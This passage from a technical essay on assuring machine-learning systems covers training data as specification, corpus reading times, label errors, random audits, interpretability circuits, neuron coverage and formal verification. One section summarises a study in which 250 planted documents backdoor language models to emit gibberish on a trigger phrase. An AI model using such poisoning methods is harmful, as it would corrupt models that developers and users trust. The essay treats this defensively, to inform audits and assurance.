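Parameter count, linear regions and VC dimension describe what an architecture could do. They can support claims about effort, such as whether a proof or an exhaustive review is feasible, but not claims about a particular model's failure rate. A regulator who treated a small parameter count as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake people made with McCabe's metric, with less justification, because larger networks often make fewer errors.

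Norms, sharpness, prequential regret and the local learning coefficient could help a little during development. If one of these measures were much higher for a new version of a model than for the last one, the developer would have reason to investigate. Before relying on a measure, the developer should vary the optimiser and the learning rate in that training process and confirm that the measure stays the same when the error rate does. Even then, the measure would only be a diagnostic, and the safety case would still need to establish the failure rate some other way.

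Of the measures discussed here, only a description-length bound leads directly to a limit on error with a stated confidence, which is a claim that can be used in an assurance argument. It is most promising for small models with a clear definition of failure, especially when labelled data are so scarce that a developer would rather train on all of them than reserve some for testing. For large models, the bound is too weak by several orders of magnitude. A held-out test usually gives a much tighter limit, which does not depend on the model's size.

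Better compression would not remove all the uncertainty either. Like a confidence interval, a generalisation bound is valid only if the training samples came from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet. For the pedestrian detector from the dry city, even a perfect bound would apply only to dry weather, so a developer who wants to use it in the wet city has to look at the data.

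## What does the volume of training data do to the specification?

A specification helps assurance because people can read it, see what it leaves out and correct its mistakes. Engineers who assess an airliner's braking software can compare its code with written requirements. The developer of a pedestrian detector has a large collection of labelled photographs instead, and may treat it as the requirement. Bensalem and colleagues repeat a slogan for this practice, "data is the new specification". The slogan is partly right, since the training examples determine much of what a model learns, but a data set becomes harder to read, check for omissions and correct as it grows.

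### The training set as an implicit specification

A specification can define a program by the output it should give for each input, or by the rules it must follow to compute that output. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call the first extensional and the second intensional. A training set resembles an extensional specification with nearly all its entries missing. Even for grey images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possibilities, and no data set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Training determines the network's output for the rest, but two networks can give the same output for every training image and different outputs for a new one, and nothing in the training set shows which is wrong. Kroll and Berzins ask what an engineer should verify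 such a system against.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification applies to a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. It may also contain few examples of the most dangerous situations, which are often rare. They also estimated how losing the specification affects verification and testing under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. When they weighted the standard's methods by how strongly it recommends them, only about half remained usable, even if people can understand the model's internals.

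The underlying problem is the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they have specified. It arises when their intentions are vaguer and more varied than the written specification. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* attributes the gap to three causes: an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to a machine that does not understand the context as they do. The Warsaw accident showed that a gap can exist even in a few lines of conventional logic, but it is usually much wider in machine learning.

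Pedestrian detection shows how hard it is to write a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki try to define a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. Nearly everything that fits this description is a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is behind a parked van. They also try a condition that every pedestrian must meet, which is to be less than 8 feet tall. Almost all pedestrians meet it, but so do most dogs and dustbins. Even the first definition cannot be applied directly to an image, because somebody would first have to define "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Sometimes the pixels are not enough to identify a pedestrian. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin, and only its location shows this.

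Engineers can still write down part of what they want. For example, they can require that moving a person slightly within the image does not change the classification. Unlike a training example, this constraint applies to every image, so engineers can use it to generate more data, choose an architecture or check the finished model. They can also set tolerances. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that the box a model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) proposes that the model must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Engineers then have to choose N, the range and the accuracy for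 the particular vehicle.

These are real requirements, and an assessor can test a model against them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, uses written requirements for both performance and robustness. But each requirement depends on somebody already knowing where the pedestrians are, and in practice that knowledge comes from the people who labelled the images. Their labelling instructions, which might cover cyclists pushing their bicycles or faces on posters, may be the closest thing the project has to a written definition of "pedestrian".

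The gap is wider still for a language model, because its pretraining text, which it learns from first, has no labels for good and bad behaviour. The text contains true and false statements about the same subjects, and the training objective rewards the model for predicting both. That objective does not include the developer's intention that the model should answer truthfully. Developers try to add this intention with further training, but the pretraining text still shapes what the model knows and how it behaves.

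### How long would it take to read a training set?

An assessor would have to read the training data to review an implicit specification the way they would a written one. Few developers publish their pretraining text, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About three-quarters of the text comes from web pages, and most of the rest comes from scientific papers and computer code.

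To convert tokens into words, one can use the figures for the institute's previous model, which split text into tokens in the same way. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens contained 3.48 trillion words, or about 0.89 words per token. The Olmo 3 corpus therefore has roughly 5.3 trillion words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The calculation is then

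5.3 trillion words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 22 billion minutes ≈ 370 million hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, reading the training data once would take about 185,000 person-years, or 185 years for a thousand people. The estimate is rough because code and mathematics take longer to read than prose, while readers could skip duplicate documents.

Olmo 3 is not especially large either. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model trained on 25 trillion tokens, which would take about 780,000 person-years to read at the same rate. DeepSeek trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, which would take about a million person-years.

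Reviewing the training data as a specification would take more than reading every document once, because a reviewer also has to look for requirements that contradict each other. The documents in the Olmo 3 corpus form about 7 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction. A reviewer would also have to judge what the model will learn from each document, which nobody can reliably do.

### Volume without coverage

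Even a very large data set may not contain an example of everything, so someone may still need to read it. One reason is that large collections contain many duplicates. After the Olmo 3 researchers removed obviously unsuitable web pages, 67% of the remaining 38.7 billion documents were exact copies of others.

Another reason is that possible scenes far outnumber the images in even a very large dataset. Suppose an engineer describes street scenes by 20 attributes, such as the weather, the time of day, the road surface, and the pedestrian's clothing and posture, and allows 5 values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A billion images that each showed a different combination would cover about 0.001% of them. Real images would cover far less, because most show common conditions. If rain at night, a pedestrian in a wheelchair and a dazzling reflection each occur independently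 in 1% of images, all three occur together in one image in a million. Collecting ten times as many images on the same roads would yield ten times as many of these scenes, but they would still make up only one image in a million.

Software testers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings. Their usual compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 190 pairs of attributes and 25 combinations of values per pair, or 4,750 combinations in all. Each scene covers 190 of them, and known constructions cover all 4,750 in at most 50 scenes. Testers justify the compromise by experience. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 that the failures they studied in ordinary software came from combinations of a few conditions, often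 one or two.

Pairwise coverage leaves out most combinations of three or more attribute values. This example has 142,500 combinations of three values, and 50 scenes can include at most 40% of them. For combinations of four values, the limit is 8%. A detector that fails only when a wheelchair user crosses a wet road at night could therefore pass every test in a complete pairwise set. Testers can require coverage of every combination of three values instead, but the number of scenes needed grows quickly as the combinations get larger.

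It is also doubtful that experience with ordinary software carries over. A programmer who writes a branch for rain usually makes it work for all rain or for none, so one test can reveal a good deal. A network may recognise a pedestrian in one rainy image and miss the same person in a nearly identical one, so a single success for each pair is weak evidence. The list of attributes also comes from the engineers. If none of them thought to include people carrying large umbrellas, the data could cover all 95 trillion combinations without containing one such person. Full coverage is therefore only a modest reason for confidence. Coverage figures are more useful for finding gaps, such as an empty cell for wheelchair users at night, which is a clear reason to collect more data.

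### Defects that survive in large data sets

Some of the examples that do exist have wrong labels. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection. A perfect classifier would therefore appear to fail on about 3% of an average test set of this kind, so such a set cannot support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

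Later audits found similar problems in tests for language models. In 2024, Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained an error. The error rate varied by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked were faulty. Both audits concern test sets, which are small and used by many researchers. Training sets are much larger and probably get less scrutiny per item.

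The uneven spread of labelling errors matters more than their average rate. If labellers make occasional random slips, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the model can still learn the right pattern. But if they consistently overlook wheelchair users, the model learns to do the same, and its mistakes will be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same people.

Developers have also assumed that good data dilute bad data, so a harmful document matters less in a larger collection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for documents that an attacker plants. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish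 whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, showed the same pattern: the number of harmful examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

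The result undermines any argument based on the proportion of clean data. A developer could show that 99.9998% of the training tokens were harmless and still have a model that somebody had altered. Ordinary tests might not reveal the change, since the models behaved normally when the phrase was absent. But the largest of these models was small by current standards, and gibberish is fairly easy to teach. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to alter a model with a trillion parameters, but the experiments give no reason to expect its larger training set to protect it.

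### Written requirements, filters and records

The best reply to these difficulties is that a developer can write requirements for the data set, which people can read and check instead of the data. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the data should cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous, so that the error rate is lowest there. The requirements for a pedestrian detector might demand 5,000 images of wheelchair users, a third of them taken at night, with two people labelling each image independently. An assessor can review such a document in an afternoon and trace each line to a hazard. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds that the safety argument should separately support the claims that the developer selected suitable data and that the labels are accurate enough.

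Computer-generated images can fill gaps in the training data that would take years to fill on the road, and their labels are correct by construction. But the developer then has to show that the images resemble what a real camera would record.

For text, developers rely mainly on automated filtering. Olmo 3 describes a pipeline that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short pages and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A trained classifier then scored each document for quality. No team could do this work by hand. Because every rule applies to every document, filters have some of the generality that a specification should have.

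The quality classifier, though, is a small machine learning model. Its makers defined quality by giving it examples of good and bad text, which recreates the specification problem on a smaller scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a failure of this kind at Nvidia. The developers translated web pages into English to get more training text, and their classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative pages, including advertisements and everyday conversations. The developers noticed this only after training had begun. For the published version of the data, they ran another filter, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved accuracy in an internal comparison.

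People can find kinds of defects that no existing rule covers. While inspecting code in the training data for the previous Olmo model by hand, researchers found files that were mostly numbers or encoded binary data. They then wrote a rule to discard any document in which a single word made up more than 30% of the text. Human inspection and filtering work well together provided that the defect has a feature a rule can detect.

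Provenance records document where data came from and what the developer did to it. If a source later proves unreliable, the developer can also use these records to find all the data that came from it and work out which models used that data. Outsiders can seldom check such records. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the public documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. Releases of weights alone met 5.19 criteria on average, while those that also gave substantial access to training code and data met 16.07. Of the 27 weights-only releases, 23 disclosed the size of the data set, but only five adequately described how the developer had acquired the data.

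Documentation did not steadily improve either. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases, each pair from the same model family, and counted 28 criteria newly met and 38 no longer met. Meta's first Llama report, for example, named the data sources and gave the proportion of each, but the later reports gave no equivalent breakdown. DeepSeek's model card for V4 sorts its pretraining data into two broad categories, public and licensed. A low score means only that the public documents were insufficient, and a developer may keep better records internally. An independent assessor would need access to those records to trace bad data, because the size of a corpus, such as 32 trillion tokens, does not help with that.

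### What a random audit can exclude

A developer can also have people check a random sample of documents, which takes much less work than reading everything and supports a statistical claim about the whole collection. If a share p of the documents is defective, the probability that n randomly chosen documents are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. When auditors find no defects, they can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, any defect rate above roughly 3/n. This limit does not depend on the size of the collection, so an audit of 3,000 documents bounds the defect rate as tightly for a trillion documents as for a million.

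The number of defects that might remain does depend on the size of the collection. The following table applies the formula to the Olmo 3 corpus, where the average document has about 1,370 words and takes just under six minutes to read. The table assumes that the auditors find no defects and would have recognised any they saw.

| Documents audited | Defect rate excluded with 95% confidence | Defective documents that could remain | Reading time |
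|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 39 million | 29 hours |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 3.9 million | 290 hours |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 390,000 | 1.4 person-years |
| 3 million | above 0.0001% | 3,900 | 140 person-years |
| 46 million | above 0.0000065% | 250 | 2,200 person-years |

An audit of 3,000 documents is affordable and would expose any widespread problem, such as the label errors in ImageNet, but it would have about one chance in 5,000 of including any of 250 planted documents. To have a 95% chance of including one, the auditors would have to read 46 million documents, and they would then have to recognise the planted document among the other strange text on the web.

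Even without an attacker, an audit can miss defects that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose a set of one million street images includes 500 wheelchair users, and the labellers missed 300 of them. The error rate for the whole set is only 0.03%. A random audit of 3,000 images would include one or two wheelchair users on average, and would find none of the errors about 40% of the time. The auditors could then correctly report an error rate below 0.1%, even though most of the labels for wheelchair users were wrong.

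Auditors can remedy this by sampling each important group separately. If they checked 100 of the 500 images with wheelchair users, they would find about 60 errors and could have the whole group relabelled. This takes very little work, but somebody has to think of the group beforehand and be able to find its members without relying on the faulty labels. Planted documents belong to no group that an auditor could list in advance. A developer can guard against them by restricting which sources enter the training set, or by looking for their effects in the trained network.

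## Can a trained network be reviewed and covered by tests as code is?

Engineers who cannot check all the training data can still examine the network it produced. With ordinary code, reviewers read the program and trace each part to a requirement, and testers measure how much of the program their tests execute. Both methods work because a program consists of parts with separate jobs.

### Tracing a requirement to weights

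An infusion pump might be required to count each key press only once. A programmer could meet this requirement with a few lines of code that ignore a second signal arriving within 50 milliseconds of the first. A reviewer can read those lines, follow the trace link back to the requirement, and delete them to confirm that the "key bounce" fault returns. If any lines have no trace link, somebody has to explain why they are there.

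Suppose a pedestrian detector has to recognise wheelchair users at night. Nobody wrote a group of weights for this purpose. Training adjusted nearly every weight at every step, mostly in response to images without a wheelchair. The network also uses largely the same weights for every image. Almost every weight is therefore linked to almost every requirement, so tracing these links doesn't help a reviewer narrow down which weights to check.

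In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), Markus Borg asks whether a trace link should end at the code that calls the machine learning library, the architecture, the weights or particular training examples. He suspects that a safety case may need several of these. Links to training examples are probably the most useful because they show that the developer tried to teach the required behaviour, although they do not show that the network learned it.

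In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) propose tracing neurons to features instead, by recording the conditions under which each neuron becomes active. When they tried this on a network that predicts motion in motorway traffic, they could do it only partly with the available techniques.

One obstacle is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their outputs, with the directions 120 degrees apart. One neuron then responds to all three features and the other to two of them, so neither has a single meaning. This works as long as the features rarely occur together (if all three do, they cancel out). This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

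### How much can interpretability research explain?

Interpretability researchers try to extract parts that a person can read from a trained network. To find features, they often train a second network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, then name each direction after the inputs that activate it. They also look for circuits, small sets of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour.

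In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two ideas. They replaced part of each layer with a readable substitute made of features, then graphed how the features influenced each other on a single prompt. When they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. They tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. This is close to changing a line of code and rerunning the program, as a code reviewer does.

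How much of a model such work explains depends on the measure. One common measure is the share of the loss recovered. If a model's loss is 2 nats, rises to 8 when researchers delete a layer's output, and is 2.3 when they replace it with the readable substitute, the substitute recovers (8 − 2.3) / (8 − 2), or 95%. Even so, the remaining 0.3 nats can be the difference between a large model and a much smaller one. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that putting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 left it performing like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

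Stricter measures give lower figures. Anthropic's substitute network predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers also reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is impressive for research but low for a code review. They said that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

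The work is also slow. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 3,000 sampled prompts would take about 4.5 person-years, and about 2,250 of them would remain unexplained at the same success rate.

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read. In another 2025 project at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues forced nearly all the weights of small language models to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The method is promising for small components, but it takes far more computing power than ordinary training.

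### Do circuits hold beyond the inputs used to find them?

Researchers usually accept a circuit after checking that it gives nearly the same output as the whole network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether that agreement survives very small changes to the inputs. They searched for circuits in small image networks by removing one component at a time and keeping each removal that left the output scores within a set tolerance. One version checked the scores on sampled images. The other used a verification tool to prove the scores stayed within tolerance for every image in a small neighbourhood around each sample.

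| Task | Sampled circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Average components, sampled and proved | Average seconds, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

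Most of the sampled circuits therefore failed on images almost identical to those used to find them. The proved circuits all held, by construction, and needed only a few more components. This suggests that the usual method removes slightly too much and a reviewer should not rely on a circuit checked only on samples. But the proofs took thousands of times longer, covered only small neighbourhoods and depended on verification tools that cannot yet handle the largest networks.

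The result also depends on how researchers treat the components outside the circuit, whose outputs they typically set to zero or to an average value. When Hadad and colleagues let those outputs take any values they could have within the neighbourhood, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zero or average values still matched the network.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

Faster computers may not solve the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. In it, a circuit is sufficient if its neurons alone reproduce the network's output. The whole network is always sufficient, so the useful question is whether a sufficient circuit exists with at most a chosen number of neurons. A set of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets.

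Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even for a single input. A proposed circuit is quick to check by running it, but no known method always finds one in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem belongs to a harder class, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching through the inputs. The researchers suggest that this difference between one input and all inputs helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a data set often fail elsewhere.

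Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallower. Unless some widely held conjectures are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is hard in the same ways.

One easier problem is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary. To find one for a given input, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the end of the list. The complete network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron makes the output wrong. A binary search can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 checks. The circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that it does not need.

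A more patient search can remove neurons until no single one can go, but even this may not give the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. It combines the components with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ 0 = x₂

The first three components form a sufficient circuit, and removing any one of them makes it insufficient. Yet the first component alone is also sufficient, and so are the second and fourth together. Two reviewers could therefore give different explanations of the same behaviour and both be right.

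Other options are to use general-purpose solvers, which often work well on NP-complete problems in practice, or to ask narrower questions. For example, it is easy to find neurons that respond to one set of images and not another, and it is feasible to check whether removing neurons from a small, named group changes the output. The hardness results describe the worst case, so a trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.

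A safety reviewer may not need the smallest circuit, since a larger one can still be correct. Faithfulness is the bigger problem, because a circuit that explains how the network processes one image of a wheelchair user provides little evidence about how it processes the next. The few lines that the code reviewer reads, by contrast, handle every key press.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

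Testers can measure structural coverage without understanding the program. The strictest common form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical airborne software. A decision is an expression that determines which branch the program takes, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts that make it up. The tests must make every condition and decision true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own.

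A simplified rule for an aircraft's spoilers is to deploy them if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
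| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate weight in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate wheel spin. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would have failed. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ, so 20 conditions could take as few as 21 tests instead of about a million.

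The measure is most useful when it finds a gap. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so an uncovered condition means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code is unnecessary. The measure cannot reveal a wrong requirement. Test 3, for example, resembles the readings at Warsaw, and the software would have passed it.

### Why the literal translation fails

According to Cheng and colleagues, a single test satisfies MC/DC for a neural network whose neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, because the code has no branches. If the neurons use ReLU, each one contains an "if", and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so they conclude that MC/DC becomes intractable.

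That conclusion is too strong if one reads MC/DC literally. Each ReLU has only one condition, so 300 neurons require 600 outcomes, and a modest set of tests might produce most of them. But covering these outcomes is not enough, because it leaves out the combinations of active neurons, which determine the linear formula the network applies. Covering every on/off pattern of 300 neurons could take up to 2³⁰⁰ tests, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. Many of the patterns may be impossible for any input to produce, but testers would have to work out which ones.

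### Neuron coverage and its descendants

Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed a measure called neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input, and corresponds roughly to the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. They tested 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten random inputs executed every line of the Python code for each network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34% and was only 0.3% for one large image network.

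Neuron coverage is therefore harder to satisfy than code coverage, but it is still coarse, because a single strong response counts a neuron as covered. Researchers soon proposed finer versions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines most of the versions in the table below, and *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the one inspired by MC/DC.

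| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Produce outputs in each of k equal sections of the range each neuron had in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron both above and below its training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron above its training range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer at least once |
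| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a change in one neuron's sign can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer |

Engineers can calculate such measures easily. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports six of them. Interpreting the results is much harder. An uncovered branch in the spoiler code corresponds to a particular situation, such as landing without wheel spin, but an uncovered neuron usually does not. Bensalem and colleagues point out that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, so their coverage may be unrelated to the property under test.

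It is also unclear how much coverage is enough. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit networks that *DeepXplore* examined, although all three networks were about 98% to 99% accurate. A set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors. Under a 90% requirement, the image set would have failed for all three digit networks and the PDF set would have passed for all the malware detectors, regardless of what faults either set had found.

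### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

*DeepXplore* alters an image until similar networks disagree about it, which indicates that at least one of them is wrong. It can also try to raise neuron coverage. In three runs with 2,000 starting images each, adding this coverage goal raised coverage by only 1 to 2 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by about 10% to 14%. It also increased the average distance between the original and altered images by 7% to 30%, which the researchers interpreted as greater diversity. But the method could only brighten or darken the images in this experiment, so a larger distance meant a bigger change in brightness, not a new kind of scene.

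If a method searches for errors and coverage at the same time, its results do not show which goal was responsible for its success. Li and colleagues raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, were spread throughout the finely divided space that such coverage measures define, while natural inputs were sparse. A search for errors can therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space, whether or not it increases coverage. They concluded that the deliberate search for errors probably explained the earlier successes of such methods. Their study was preliminary, but larger experiments followed.

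In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues added an adjustable term to existing algorithms for generating adversarial examples. The term favoured inputs that activated more neurons, which let them vary coverage separately from the search for attacks. Raising coverage produced test sets that found fewer defects, looked less natural and led to predictions spread less evenly across the classes. This is strong evidence against using coverage as a target, though the defects were successful attacks and not faults from ordinary use.

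Other studies compared coverage with model quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined 100 networks and 25 measures and found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared a coverage-driven test generator with a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to find errors. The coverage-driven tests were less effective at finding defects, and when the model was retrained on them, its quality did not rise along with coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated this work with a larger model and higher-resolution images, and the gradient-based method again did better.

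Newer measures are designed to avoid these weaknesses. One, proposed in 2023, measures how the outputs of a whole layer vary together instead of counting neurons separately. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that this score can fall when testers add a test and can depend on the order of the tests. Code coverage has neither problem, and a score with these problems would be hard for an assessor to interpret.

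### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Coverage may still help testers decide which inputs to try. In coverage-guided fuzzing of a neural network, a program changes existing inputs at random, keeps those that activate the network in a new way, and uses them as starting points for further changes. *TensorFuzz* (2018) used this method to find inputs that caused numerical errors, and others for which a network and a compressed version of it gave different outputs. A program can detect both kinds of failure without being given the right answer, so it can check millions of unlabelled inputs.

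Some of the comparisons supported the use of coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* found that structural measures and measures that ignore the network's structure complemented each other. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, also argue that using both kinds gives more assurance than using structural measures alone. The replication of Yan's study found that retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had exposed. Gradient-based attacks and coverage-driven tests therefore find partly different problems, which gives a developer some reason to use both.

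A more selective coverage measure might guide testing better. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that contribute most to a network's decisions and then measure whether the tests exercise different combinations of those neurons' typical values. They report that this helps distinguish test sets with different kinds of content. It also brings coverage closer to interpretability, because testers have to work out which neurons matter before they can measure coverage.

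Even a good method for finding faults does not measure how often they occur in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates reliability. If a fuzzer finds 500 failures among a million altered street images, the developer cannot conclude that the detector fails on 0.05% of images in use, because the fuzzer selected images for their novelty and not according to the operational profile. The developer can still investigate what the 500 images have in common and test the next version of the detector on them.

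## Can a large network be proved correct over all its inputs?

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. Even small models have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, such images. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and most models accept much longer ones.

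Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, avoid this problem by analyzing many inputs at once. They can prove useful properties of some networks, but the properties are narrow and the networks are thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

### How a proof avoids trying every input

Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to test one by one. A program that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A proof can still cover them all, because the program has only two branches. It returns the first number if that number is larger, and the second otherwise. The proof relies on the program's structure, which divides the inputs into a few groups and treats all the inputs in a group the same way, and on a specification that gives the right answer for each group.

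A neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions too, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, so the same approach can work. One of his examples uses three ReLU units to compute the larger of two numbers exactly:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference if x₁ is larger.

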